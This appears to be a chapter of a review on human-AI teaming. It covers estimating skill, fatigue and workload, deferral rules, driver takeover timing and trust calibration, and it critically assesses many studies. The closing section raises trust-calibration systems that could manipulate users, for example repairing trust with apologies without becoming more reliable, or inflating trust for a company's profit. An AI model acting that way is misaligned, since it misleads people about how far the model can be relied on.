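An error rate doesn't show why someone fails, and the reason can affect how to help them. In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) used simulated users' routes through a T-shaped maze to infer how quickly they forget. A user has to look at an object in one room, remember it, and walk to the arm of the maze that contains the same object. At every step, each memory of the object has a fixed chance of disappearing. If that chance is 40%, a memory survives three steps 0.6³ = 22% of the time. Users with perfect memory looked once and went straight to the right arm, while very forgetful ones went back to check.

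The software compares each move with the moves that would be likely at different rates of forgetting. Suppose a forgetful user has a 50% chance of going back at some point in the maze, and a user with a good memory has a 5% chance. If both types were equally likely beforehand, seeing the user go back raises the probability that the user is forgetful from 50% to 0.50/(0.50 + 0.05) = 91%. By the 45th step, the average error in the estimated rate of forgetting was 90% lower than after the first step.

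Zhu and colleagues used these estimates to train an assistant. It rarely helped users with good memories and gave moderately forgetful users more reminders of what they had seen. It increasingly told the most forgetful users where to go, because they would soon forget a reminder. However, the users were simulated, and the researchers used the same model of memory to create them and to interpret their moves. Real people might go back out of caution, and the software would classify this as forgetting.

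Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Observation to Intervention* that some biases can't be detected from actions alone. Suppose two treatments work 80% and 60% of the time, but a doctor overlooks a quarter of the successes. She then sees success rates of 60% and 45%, and her choices follow the same pattern as those of an unbiased doctor whose treatments really work 60% and 45% of the time. An observer who sees only the choices can't tell the two doctors apart, however long they watch. Zhu and colleagues avoid this problem by giving their software the layout of the maze and a record of what the user has seen.

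A machine can detect some biases by intervening. In the model of confirmation bias that Biechy and colleagues use, people who strongly believe in an option barely register its failures. If the machine makes the option fail many times in a row, a biased person keeps choosing it after an unbiased person would have abandoned it. This test wouldn't detect the bias of the doctor who overlooks successes, because she registers failures normally. It would also be hard to justify in a hospital, since it requires falsifying results.

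### Answers influenced by the AI, and skills that change

Once people work with an AI, many of their recorded answers reflect its advice. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time, and people copy it whenever they can't solve a case. Someone who can solve half the cases will be right 95% of the time, and someone who can solve none will be right 90% of the time. Without the AI, they would score 50% and 0%.

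Peh and colleagues calculate how much this reduces the evidence. If copying succeeds at a rate *c* and the person has an even chance of solving each case alone, (1 + *c*)/(1 − *c*) assisted answers provide as much information about the person as one unaided answer. For *c* = 0.9, that is 19 assisted answers.

Skill at working with an AI is also partly separate from skill at working alone. Riedl and Weidmann's participants answered questions alone and then with one of two chatbots, and the two abilities correlated at only 0.34. Among people who answered six questions alone instead of three, the correlation was 0.64, so the true correlation may be higher than 0.34. Either way, a system can't treat someone's success with its help as proof that they would do well without it.

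Unaided answers also go out of date. An old estimate will be too low if the person has practised since, and too high if they have lost the skill through disuse. Ma and colleagues kept each person's rules fixed during the last 20 cases, but acknowledge that a longer collaboration would need regular updates. Using only recent answers makes the estimate more current but less precise. In the item response example, using the last ten answers instead of 50 widens the range from 60–73% to 51–80%. Even an up-to-date estimate describes the person's usual ability, so it won't fall when they are tired or overloaded.

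If the machine handles all routine cases, the team also stops getting evidence of whether the person can still do them. Teams could avoid this by occasionally having the person answer a routine case unaided.

### Information the machine doesn't have

A doctor who has treated a patient for years knows things that aren't in the records. Suppose 100 cases look identical to the machine. The doctor knows half of the patients and is right about 95% of them, but only 55% of the others. The machine's best estimate of the chance that the doctor is right is 75% for every case. That estimate is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, because it is the same for the patients the doctor knows and for the others. Data on more of the doctor's past decisions won't improve it.

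A common formula for the person's chance of being right leaves out what the person knows and the machine doesn't. In Nalisnick and colleagues' version, the machine multiplies the probability that each answer is correct by the probability that the person gives it, then adds the results. If a mole has a 70% chance of being melanoma and the doctor calls 80% of such moles melanoma, the formula gives her a 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% chance of being right. For these moles the result can never exceed 70%, the score for always answering "melanoma". But if the doctor has extra information about which of them are melanoma, she could be right up to 90% of the time while still calling 80% of them melanoma.

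### Asking the person

People often misjudge their own ability, so asking them how sure they are may not show whether they will get a case right. In a small study, Ma and colleagues found no significant relationship between people's stated confidence and their accuracy. Peh and colleagues make a similar point about tests of skill with AI, most of which ask people to rate themselves and so measure what they believe about their skill.

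A machine can correct a person's consistent overconfidence, just as developers can correct a model's. But if the person's confidence is unrelated to their accuracy, the correction can't show which cases they will get right, because every corrected estimate would equal their average accuracy. Confidence may be related to accuracy in experts who regularly find out whether they were right, and a small study can miss a weak relationship.

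*Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (Henrique and Santos, 2025) describes software that learns from past outcomes, rather than self-assessment, which answer is likely to be best, given the facts of a case and the opinions of the person and the AI. The software then indicates whose opinion to trust. On data from earlier studies, following its recommendations would have raised rewards by 10% to 38%. Nobody in those studies saw the recommendations, so it is unclear whether people would follow them.

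Stated confidence could still be one input among several, if the machine checks how often the person has been right at each level. But data soon run short: four levels of confidence and five types of case make 20 combinations, so 50 past answers average only 2.5 per combination. A factual question may be more useful. Asking the doctor whether she has treated this patient before would separate the two halves of the 100 identical-looking cases without requiring her to judge her own ability.

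## How a machine detects overload, fatigue and inattention

A doctor's record may show that she recognises 90% of harmless moles, but not whether she slept last night. Her *operator state* is her current workload, fatigue and attention, to the extent that they affect her performance. It can change within minutes, while her skill changes over weeks or months.

### Three ways to be near a limit

*Workload* is how much a task demands compared with what the person can handle. It can be too low or too high. *Fatigue* is a loss of capacity after long work or poor sleep, and it remains when the task gets easier. Researchers often confuse fatigue with drowsiness, according to *Towards Generalizable Drowsiness Monitoring with Physiological Sensors* (2025), although fatigue is only one cause of drowsiness. An inattentive person still has the capacity to do the task but is using it on something else,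 like the driver in San Antonio who was busy with the navigation screen.

Overload, fatigue and inattention need different responses. An alarm may bring a distracted driver's eyes back to the road, but it can't replace sleep for a tired one, and it gives an overloaded air traffic controller one more thing to deal with.

### What the signals show

Software infers overload, fatigue and inattention from signals such as eye movements. It usually records these in windows of a few seconds and reduces each window to *features*, such as the number of blinks. Developers label each window, for example as "alert" or "fatigued", and train a model to predict the label from the features. The labels usually come from the difficulty of the task or from people's own ratings, so the model can be no better than those measures.

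| Signal | What it shows best | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Eyelids | Drowsiness, through long closures | Face shape, lighting |
| Blink rate | Heavy visual work (fewer blinks) or fatigue (more) | The two effects can cancel out |
| Pupil size | Mental effort | Brightness, direction of gaze |
| Direction of gaze | Where someone is looking | People can look without noticing |
| Heart rate and its variability | Effort and stress | Exercise, very short recordings |
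| Brain activity | Workload, from moment to moment | Blinks, speech, muscle movement |
| Steering and lane position | Drowsiness on long drives | City traffic, cars that steer themselves |
| Response time, typing, errors | The effect on the task itself | People work harder to hide a problem |

Even a reliable effect can be too small to use. In *Eye-tracking metrics for estimating workload and characterizing errors in conflict detection*, Navia, Ibáñez-Gijón and colleagues (2025) had 24 students direct simulated air traffic, which none of them had done before. Their average pupil diameter was 3.41 mm with six aircraft on the screen and 3.44 mm with twelve. The difference was statistically significant, but the spread between people was about 0.32 mm, ten times as large. A reading of 3.44 mm therefore can't be used to distinguish a busy person from one with slightly larger pupils without a record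 of that person's usual pupil size.

According to the paper's abstract, pupil and blink measures explain up to 94% of the variation in workload. That figure seems to come from a correlation of −0.94 between blinks and reported workload across six scenarios. The share of variation explained is the square of the correlation, or 88%. Each of the six data points is also an average over all 24 students, so the correlation leaves out the individual differences that a real monitor has to handle.

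Combining signals helps a machine detect overload. In *REVELIO*, Oppelt, Foltyn and colleagues (2025) recorded 83 people during a memory test, simulated driving and two video games, and trained models to tell easy from demanding versions of the tasks. When tested on people who were not in the training data, models using eye tracking alone reached an AUROC of up to 0.83, compared with 0.74 for facial movements and 0.62 for bodily signals such as heartbeat and sweating. Models using all three reached 0.87.

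Eye tracking may work partly by picking up differences in what is on the screen rather than in the person, because a harder level of a game shows different things to look at. To limit this problem, the researchers included an easy condition in which people watched a recorded game and pressed buttons at random. Even so, the model failed badly on some tasks when the researchers left them out of the training data.

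### From brain waves to a simpler screen

*Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index* (Aricò, Borghini and colleagues, 2016) describes a complete system, from brain signal to automated response, built for 12 trainee air traffic controllers in Toulouse. As mental work gets harder, slow *theta* waves at the front of the brain tend to strengthen, and *alpha* waves further back tend to weaken. Each trainee first handled three minutes of light traffic and three of heavy traffic so the software could learn that person's pattern from scalp electrodes.

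During the test, the software updated a workload score eight times a second and averaged it over 30 seconds to keep the display from switching back and forth. When the average crossed the trainee's own threshold, the radar screen hid aircraft that would not enter the trainee's sector and showed only critical alerts.

The software told light from heavy traffic with 75% accuracy on the calibration recordings. Trainees reacted faster when the screen could adapt than when it couldn't (p = 0.045), and their workload in heavy traffic, as measured from brain activity, was lower (p = 0.04). They did not report significantly less workload (p = 0.068). The evidence is weak because there were only 12 trainees and the results were close to the usual cutoff of 0.05. The researchers also did not test showing the simpler screen all the time or at random moments, so trainees may have benefited from the simpler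 screen itself rather than from when it appeared.

### People the model has never met

Each trainee in Toulouse had a model fitted to them shortly beforehand. Song, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Stream Fusion of Eye-Tracking and ECG Signals for Fatigue Detection*, tested fatigue detection without this step. They recorded 34 instructors and trainees in a simulated remote control tower, where controllers watch an airfield on screens. Participants wore eye-tracking glasses and a heart monitor, and rated their fatigue from 1 to 7 after each session. The researchers labelled every five-second window as alert if that session's rating was 1 to 3 and fatigued if it was 5 to 7.

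| Fatigue detection by Song and colleagues' model | Accuracy | Fatigued windows caught |
|---|---|---|
| Tested on people who were also in the training data | 85% | 83% |
| Tested on new people | 71% | 23% |
| Tested on new people, after training on 30% of their windows | Higher than 71% | 40% |

The second result is poor, but accuracy alone doesn't show this. About 66% of all windows were alert, so a program that never detected fatigue would have been about as accurate.

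The result in the first row is too optimistic. A new window began every two seconds, so neighbouring windows shared three seconds of recording, and the researchers split the windows randomly between training and testing. The model had therefore often trained on most of the data in a test window. It could also have scored well by recognising a person who had been tired throughout a session. The result in the last row has the same problem. Song and colleagues recommend calibrating on an earlier recording and testing on a later one.

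The 23% may be too low, however. The paper also reports an average of 67% for people who had at least one fatigued window. The two figures would agree if about a third of participants had any such windows and the rest counted as 0%, although other differences suggest that the figures come from separate analyses. Among people with fatigued windows, the share of those windows that the monitor caught ranged from 0% to over 99%, so an employer could not know in advance whether it would work for a new controller.

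Models that use other signals are also often inaccurate for new people, meaning those absent from the training data. *Why Nonlinear Models Matter* (2025) tested models on new people's wearable sensor data. Average accuracy was 71% on data about stress and exercise, 63% on data from exams and 50% on data about mental load. *Facial Movement Dynamics Reveal Workload During Complex Multitasking* (2026) used video of 72 people. One set of facial measures identified a new person's level of workload with 42% accuracy, averaged over the levels. Measures of task performance reached 51%, and the two together reached 53%. A system that already records people's work may therefore detect workload better from that record than from a camera.

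### A tired person is not always wrong

Even a perfect fatigue detector would predict errors poorly. Suppose a controller makes mistakes in 2% of decisions when rested and 6% when tired, and is tired for a fifth of them. In 1,000 decisions, she makes 16 mistakes while rested and 12 while tired. The detector flags the 200 decisions she makes while tired, of which 188 are correct, and misses the 16 mistakes she makes while rested, which are more than half of the total.

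Navia and colleagues compared people who made an error with people who did not when both handled the same air traffic. Their busiest scenario began with two sets of aircraft on converging paths. The simpler conflict involved two aircraft, and only eight of the 24 students kept them safely apart. Those eight had looked at the two aircraft for an average of 36 seconds, compared with 16 seconds for the students who failed. Most of the students who failed seem not to have noticed the danger.

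In the harder conflict, which involved three aircraft, students who failed looked at the aircraft for an average of 82 seconds, compared with 69 for those who succeeded. The students who failed gave fewer instructions (0.7 against 2.2), so they had probably seen the problem but not worked out what to do. Looking for longer was associated with success in one conflict but, after allowing for the number of instructions, with failure in the other. A general workload score would not have revealed either problem, because it does not show which aircraft a person has noticed.

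This analysis explains errors after they happen and does not yet predict them. Students solved the conflicts by giving instructions to change altitude, so it is unsurprising that those who gave more of these instructions succeeded more often. The analysis also covers only one conflict of each kind.

Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception*, tried to judge individual decisions from brain activity. Seventeen people in virtual reality looked down from a simulated drone and had 2.5 seconds to decide whether each object was a target. A coloured marker showed an AI's opinion, which was sometimes wrong. The researchers trained a separate classifier for each person on brain activity from around the moment the marker appeared. They later combined the recorded decisions into simulated teams. The table shows the accuracy of teams of eight in poor light.

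| How the team decides | When the AI is wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 42.6% | 89.4% |
| Votes weighted by stated confidence | 54.4% | 91.1% |
| Brain-based classifiers only | 68.3% | 91.4% |
| Stated confidence and classifiers combined | 63.2% | 93.3% |
| Best individual in the team | 82.6% | 91.0% |

Voting normally protects a team against individual mistakes, but here the AI misled most members in the same way. Even when people accepted the AI's wrong answer, the classifiers seem to have detected signs that their brains had registered a target.

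This protection lowers accuracy when the AI is right. Majority voting was 99% accurate in those cases. Together with the table, that figure implies that the AI was wrong in about 17% of all cases, and that the classifiers alone were about 96% accurate when it was right. A team that relied on the classifiers alone instead of majority voting would lose about three percentage points of accuracy when the AI was right and gain 26 when it was wrong. Its overall accuracy would improve only if the AI were wrong more than about one time in ten.

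The classifiers may also be less accurate than they appear. The researchers tested each person's classifier on all of that person's trials, apparently including those used to train it, which would inflate its score. They did not test any classifier on another person's brain activity. The paper's very small p-values do not remove these doubts, because all 24,310 possible teams of eight draw on the same 17 people.

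### What cars must detect

The EU began phasing in drowsiness warnings for new vehicles in July 2022. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021) requires a system that switches on above 70 km/h and warns the driver at level 8 ("sleepy, some effort to keep awake") or above on a nine-point sleepiness scale. The system must monitor the car's movement for signs of drowsiness, such as fewer small steering corrections and more large, fast ones, or more wandering within the lane.

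Manufacturers have to test the system on at least ten people, each of whom must become sleepy enough to need a warning. A sample of ten is so small that a system that warned seven of the ten sleepy drivers could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from 35% to 93%. The Commission set requirements it considered attainable, citing the "relative immaturity of existing technologies".

Published results for such systems should also be read with caution. *Comparison of Lightweight Methods for Vehicle Dynamics-Based Driver Drowsiness Detection* (2025) retested existing methods on open data, and several results differed significantly from those in the original papers. The best of the four methods it compared was 88% accurate, with an AUROC of 0.85.

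These systems lose the signal they depend on when a car steers itself, because the car's path then reflects how well the software follows the lane markings, not how alert the driver is. Monitoring the driver then requires another signal, such as video from a camera facing the driver. According to the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026), all new cars and vans in the EU have needed a distraction warning since 7 July 2026. Under the technical rules, a driver who keeps looking down, for example at a phone, gets a warning after six seconds at 20 to 50 km/h and after 3.5 seconds at higher speeds, long enough for a car at 100 km/h to travel 97 metres.

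*Improving Driver Drowsiness Detection via Personalized EAR/MAR Thresholds and CNN-Based Classification* (Ersoy, Tatar and colleagues, 2026) reports 99.1% accuracy at telling open eyes from closed ones in camera images. Drowsiness is harder to detect because alert people blink too. Simpler systems measure how open the eye is and compare the result with a fixed threshold, which can misjudge people whose eyes are naturally narrower. Setting the threshold for each driver before the trip improved accuracy by 2% to 3%.

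Crash statistics cannot yet show what the 2026 rule has achieved. Some earlier field evidence comes from a 2017 study by Fitzharris, Liu and colleagues of a fleet of Australian trucks with cameras that detected drowsiness. Alarms in the cab reduced fatigue events by 66% compared with a period when the system recorded them silently, and by 95% when the company also contacted drivers straight away. The study compared successive periods rather than similar fleets, so other changes may have contributed, and it counted signs of fatigue rather than crashes. Drivers may also have rested more because they knew their employer would find out about any fatigue events.

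### Privacy and consent

The most effective version of the truck system was therefore also the most intrusive. The Next Web's *Every new EU car now needs a camera that watches the driver* calls the camera the most contentious part of the new European rules. The drowsiness regulation requires the system to work in normal operation without biometric information such as facial recognition. The system may continuously record and keep only the data it needs to function.

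These limits can make monitors less accurate. Monitors work better when calibrated to a person's usual pupil size, heartbeat or steering, which requires collecting that data and linking it to the person. The regulation allows a learning phase for the system to adjust to the driver, but a car that can't recognise a returning driver may have to repeat this phase on each trip.

At work, the purpose of the monitoring also affects whether it is legal. The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Its preamble excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue from the definition of emotion, citing systems that detect fatigue in professional pilots or drivers to prevent accidents. An employer may therefore use a camera to detect whether a driver is falling asleep, but generally not whether the driver is angry.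 The preamble does not mention mental workload, so it is less clear whether an employer may use a system that infers stress from a controller's heartbeat.

A system outside the ban must still follow other rules. The Act treats AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance or behaviour as high-risk, which brings duties such as human oversight. Data protection law also applies, and European regulators doubt that employees can usually consent freely, because refusing an employer may have consequences.

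A machine can also monitor the surroundings instead of the person. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, propose this for submarine crews who review cybersecurity alerts. Their software would rate workload as high if, for example, the submarine was tracking more than 15 contacts or had made at least three manoeuvres in the past hour. Nobody would have to wear a sensor, but the software would give a rested sailor and an exhausted one the same rating. The researchers have not yet tested whether these ratings predict how well people review alerts.

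## Using both estimates to divide work, hand over control and correct trust

A team can decide who should handle each case by estimating how likely the machine and the person are each to be right. The simplest rule, *deferral*, gives a case to the person when the person is more likely to be right. Training software to apply this rule is called *learning to defer*.

Suppose a machine and a doctor could each diagnose three skin photographs.

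| Case | Machine's chance of being right | Doctor's chance of being right | Who decides | Who decides if her time costs $5 a case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 80% | Machine | Machine |
| B | 55% | 75% | Doctor | Doctor |
| C | 72% | 75% | Doctor | Machine |

On average, the machine alone would get 2.22 of the three right, the doctor alone 2.30, and the two together 2.45.

The last column takes the cost of the doctor's time into account. If a mistake costs $100, giving her a case is worthwhile only when:

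(doctor's chance − machine's chance) × $100 > $5

Her help saves an average of $20 on case B but only $3 on case C, so the machine should keep case C. The team then gets 2.42 cases right on average instead of 2.45, but the total cost of mistakes and her time falls from $65 to $63.

Online content moderation often divides work this way, according to Nalisnick and colleagues. Software detects posts that clearly break the rules and sends ambiguous ones to people, who understand the cultural context better.

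### What the software must know to choose well

The *rejector* is the component that decides whether the person or the machine handles a case. Nalisnick and colleagues proved that a calibrated rejector minimises the team's errors only if it can separate the cases where the person is better from those where the machine is better.

Suppose a team has 100 cases, 50 of each of two types. The machine is right on 70% of each type, while the person is right on 90% of the first type and 40% of the second. A rejector that can't distinguish the types estimates the person's accuracy at 65% for every case. This estimate is perfectly calibrated, but it leads the rejector to give every case to the machine, and the team gets 70 right. A rejector that can distinguish the types gives the first to the person and the second to the machine, and the team gets 45 + 35 = 80 right.

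The more specialised a person's expertise, the finer the distinctions the rejector has to make. Nalisnick and colleagues suggest that the rejector might eventually have to capture so much of this expertise that the person is no longer needed. But it may not need that much, just as a hospital receptionist can learn which consultant is best at diagnosing rashes without being able to diagnose one.

Dividing the work is harder when the person has information that the machine lacks. In the earlier example of 100 patients who looked identical to the machine, the doctor was right about 95% of the half she knew and 55% of the rest. If the machine is right about 80%, it keeps every case because her average is only 75%, and the team gets 80 right. The best division would give her the patients she knows and the machine the rest, so the team would get 47.5 + 40 = 87.5 right. Nalisnick and colleagues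 proved that no rejector can recover this loss if it sees only what the machine sees, however much data it has. There is no loss if the hidden information would never change who should take a case. If the machine were right only half the time, the doctor should take every case, since she does better even on patients she doesn't know.

Alternatively, the doctor could judge every case and have her answer combined with the machine's. This uses her extra information but saves none of her time. It can also count the same evidence twice. Suppose the machine is 75% sure of a diagnosis, and a doctor who is right 75% of the time agrees. If their evidence is independent, the chance they are right rises to 0.5625/(0.5625 + 0.0625) = 90%. If she reached her answer from the same features of the same image, the chance may still be 75%.

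Nalisnick and colleagues found signs of this problem when they combined a classifier's probabilities with labels that 145 people gave the same photographs. The best-calibrated version of the classifier never produced the best combined result. They then simulated doctors diagnosing skin lesions. When the doctor saw only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location, the best-calibrated classifier did produce the best combined result. Combining answers therefore works best when the two partners have different information, which is where deferral performs worst.

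### How much warning a driver needs

Deferral suits separate cases that a person can consider from the beginning. A driver who takes over from a car joins a task already under way, so the system also has to compare how long it has until it reaches its limit with how long the driver needs to take control.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on handovers of control between cars and drivers. It measures takeover time from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. An analysis of 520 cases that it cites found an average of 2.72 seconds, but the averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Some drivers take much longer than average, so a system designed for the average driver would give them too little time.

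Drivers can also start steering before they understand the traffic around them. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* describes an experiment in which people watched videos of a three-lane road and then reproduced the positions of the vehicles. They needed 7 to 20 seconds of video to do this well, and at least 20 seconds to judge the vehicles' relative speeds.

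Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution mechanism and progressive reshaping model of driving behaviors*, had 15 drivers take over in a simulator and steer around an obstacle. Drivers barely steered during the first second, oversteered between about two and six seconds, and had stable control after six. In some trials they had only six seconds' notice, so their steering would have become stable just as they ran out of time. With less notice, drivers spent less time looking around before choosing a lane, and may have chosen before they understood the scene. The timings are approximate, because the researchers based them largely on plots for three drivers.

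Asking drivers to watch the road before they need to take control can help. In the simulator study *How Does Approaching a Lead Vehicle and Monitoring Request Affect Drivers' Takeover Performance?*, about 18% to 26% of drivers who had no such request took control before looking back at the road, so for a moment neither the driver nor the car was monitoring it. With the earlier request, less than 2.6% took control before looking.

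A warning can also come too early. Drivers may take it for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues therefore propose adapting the warning to the driver and the situation:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

Liang and colleagues consider the driver's physical readiness and direction of gaze the best-tested predictors of takeover time. In the studies they compared, the recommended time budgets ranged from 5 to 15 seconds and left an average buffer of 6 seconds. With that buffer, a driver expected to need 3 seconds would get 9, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 250 metres. The 6 seconds is only a rough guide because the studies judged success differently. Liang and colleagues expect results to improve and then worsen as the time budget grows, but they leave it to future experiments to find the best budget.

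A car can give nine seconds' warning only if it detects its limit nine seconds ahead. In road tests described in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two cars prompted the driver to take over only about half a second before they left their lane. Better prediction of the driver's takeover time would not have helped, because the cars detected their limits too late.

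### A robot that reassesses itself

A robot's estimate of its chances of success can go out of date during a task, but rerunning a long simulation every second to update it may take too much computing. In *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024), a robot reran the simulation only when events differed from its predictions.

Before setting off, the robot simulates its journey ten times, reports its confidence, and stores its predicted position for each second. Once a second during the journey, it calculates the probability of being at least as far from its predicted position as it is now. Suppose the simulations predicted that it would have travelled 5 metres by now, with a standard deviation of 1 metre, but it has travelled only 3. The probability of being at least two standard deviations out is about 4.6%. If the threshold is 5%,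 this result falls below it, so the robot runs new simulations from its current position and updates its report.

This probability is close to 1 when events match the robot's predictions and close to 0 when they don't. The researchers measured it over 20 journeys in each of three conditions, in simulation and with a real robot.

| What the robot's model left out | Average in simulation | Average with the real robot |
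|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Ground that disturbs its movement | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| An obstacle blocking its path | 0.08 | 0.26 |

Each check took 0.003 seconds, and each new set of simulations took about 46 seconds. Higher thresholds triggered more simulations, which kept the robot's confidence more accurate but took longer. The researchers favoured a threshold close to zero. But with the real robot, rough ground lowered the average only to 0.60, so a threshold of 0.05 might miss this kind of problem.

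In ten demonstrations, researchers put a cardboard box in the real robot's path. The robot stopped, ran new simulations and reported "very bad confidence". The supervisor steered it around the box and handed back control. The robot then reported "very good confidence" and finished the journey. The supervisor was the paper's first author, so the demonstrations show that the system works but not that it helps other people decide when to take over. A 46-second wait is acceptable for a stationary robot but not for a moving car.

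New simulations help only if the robot can identify what has changed. The robot could add the box to its model because the box carried a printed marker that its camera could recognise. Ice that the robot couldn't detect would still be missing from the new simulations.

### Estimating trust and acting on it

Besides assessing themselves, some systems estimate the person's trust and try to correct it when it doesn't match what the machine can do. Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, built one for labelling images:

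1. A classifier labels an image, and a second network estimates the chance that the label is right.
2. A third network estimates the person's trust on a scale from 0 to 100. It uses the classifier's recent accuracy and confidence, and whether the person has gone along with its requests.
3. The system displays either "I Need Assistance" or "I Do Not Need Assistance".
4. The person has five seconds to decide whether to label the image instead.
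5. The system shows the classifier's label and confidence, and the person rates their trust.

Sixteen engineers and scientists from the researchers' own company tested the system in two rounds of eight. Each worked with two classifiers, both 80% accurate. One took its confidence from ordinary class probabilities, and the other from a network trained to recognise its mistakes. The table shows the first round's averages for 50 images.

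| | Ordinary probabilities | Trained self-assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels people accepted | 4.75 | 2.37 |
| Images people labelled when the classifier was right | 9.37 | 4.1 |
| Team's accuracy | 90% | 95% |

Average trust was also 34% higher with trained self-assessment, and the second round had similar results. The game gave no points for either kind of error in the table, so people scored about 72% with ordinary probabilities and 87% with trained self-assessment. Leaving everything to the classifier would have scored 80%, but with ordinary probabilities people stepped in unnecessarily so often that they did worse than that.

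This is evidence for better self-assessment, but not for estimating trust, because the system handled trust the same way with both classifiers. In the first round, it did not use the trust estimate. It asked for help when its confidence fell below a threshold. The threshold dropped by five points whenever the person refused a request and rose by five whenever they stepped in unasked. Someone who trusted the classifier too much and kept refusing would therefore get fewer requests, when correcting their trust would require more. In the second round, the system used the trust estimate to predict whether the person would help, which may differ from whether they should.

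In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, Okamura and Yamada (2020) instead inferred trust from people's choices. Their software detects overtrust when a person leaves a task to the machine despite being more likely to get it right themselves. Unlike Lee and See's definition, this criterion doesn't count someone as overtrusting a machine if they overestimate it but still do the task by hand.

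In an online experiment, people flew a simulated drone over roads and checked for potholes, either by looking at a photograph or by using the drone's automatic inspection. The automatic inspection was right 90% of the time until a storm began, then 50%. An on-screen indicator always showed its current reliability. Some people received one of four warnings if they used the automatic inspection during the storm and had also used it at at least one of the previous two checkpoints.

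| Warning | Inspected by hand in good weather | Inspected by hand in the storm | Accuracy in the storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Red triangle | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| "This choice might not be a good idea" | 17% | 63% | 72% |
| Drone with cartoon eyes | 20% | 37% | 62% |

Without a warning, people hardly changed their behaviour, even though the indicator showed that reliability had dropped. The written warning had the largest effect. It also significantly improved people's ability to tell which roads had potholes, but the differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant. People who inspected by hand in the storm were right about 86% of the time, so even the group with the written warning relied on the drone too much.

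The analysis covers only the 116 of 194 participants who inspected at least 15 checkpoints. No group received warnings at random times, so the experiment can't show whether detecting overtrust made the warnings more effective. The researchers controlled the drone's accuracy, so they knew when people were better than the drone. A real system would have to estimate this.

### Methods not yet tested with people

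Two other methods have been tested only on existing data or in simulation. Henrique and Santos developed software that learns from past outcomes whose opinion to follow. It is a *contextual bandit*, a type of algorithm that chooses an option based on the facts of each case and adjusts later choices according to the resulting reward.

The researchers replayed 8,619 diagnoses in which 21 specialists had judged videos of bowel lesions with an AI's advice. When the rewards are converted to accuracy, the specialists were right 80% of the time before seeing the advice and 85% after, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. One bandit algorithm reached 96%, another 90% and a third 75%, which is lower than the specialists achieved without advice. The reported gains of 10% to 38% appear to compare the AI alone with whichever of the three algorithms did best on each dataset, but a hospital would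 have to choose its algorithm before seeing the results.

There were only 504 videos, so each lesion appeared about 17 times, which may have made the later cases easier to predict. The method also requires the right answer immediately after each decision, but a doctor may wait weeks for a test result.

The planner in *When not to help* sometimes withholds advice so that people will pay attention when they need it. In its model, *engagement* is the probability that a person follows advice. Each piece of advice they didn't need cuts engagement by 30%, while advice that saves them from a mistake raises it. After five unnecessary pieces in a row, engagement falls from 100% to 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Someone who gets 30% of hard cases right alone would then get 0.17 + 0.83 × 0.3 = 42% right with advice, compared with 100% if they always followed it.

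In one simulation, people made 91% of decisions correctly with the planner, 85% with constant advice and 77% with no advice. In another set of simulations with the same settings, the figures were 86.6%, 83.6% and 65.1%, so the planner's advantage over constant advice was only 3 percentage points. This advantage disappeared when people got 80% or fewer of the easy cases right on their own, because the planner's best option was then to advise on every case.

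The simulated advice was never wrong, so any loss of engagement was harmful. With a fallible machine, someone who sometimes ignores advice might avoid some of its mistakes. The planner also assumes that people can tell whether they would have been right without help. Researchers still need to measure how quickly real people lose interest.

### When neither the person nor the machine is good enough

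The deferral rule always assigns the decision to either the human or the machine, even if both are likely to be wrong. Suppose the machine has a 40% chance of diagnosing a patient correctly and the doctor has a 35% chance. If a mistake costs $100, the expected cost is $60 with the machine and $65 with the doctor. If a further test costs $30 and would show the correct diagnosis, ordering it is better than accepting either opinion.

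Deciding whether to order the test requires more accurate estimates than deferral does, because deferral only requires knowing whether the machine or the doctor is more likely to be right. If the machine had a 95% chance of being right and the doctor 90%, the team would still choose the machine, but the test would waste money.

In a car, the third option is often to stop. According to *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, two studies found that drivers could hardly ever regain stable control in some situations. They recommend that the car then stop automatically without asking the driver to take over. In another study, some drivers braked but did nothing else to avoid a collision. Stopping also has risks. The car that the Ford hit in San Antonio was stationary on an interstate. The system must therefore recognise when neither partner can cope, and do so while the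 car can still reach a safe place to stop.

### Whether correcting trust is manipulation

A system that estimates people's trust could be used to manipulate them. De Visser, Momen and colleagues, in *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams*, describe "repairing" trust that is too low and "dampening" trust that is too high. Henrique and Santos list apologies, denials and promises among the repair methods researchers have proposed. An apology may restore trust without making the machine any more reliable. A company that profits when people use its product also has a reason to repair trust more often than dampen it.

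Warmsley and colleagues reply that their aim is not simply to raise trust, and that the increase they observed was a by-product of calibrating it. Any machine also affects trust through its successes and failures, so leaving trust alone is not a neutral choice if people rely on the machine where it fails.

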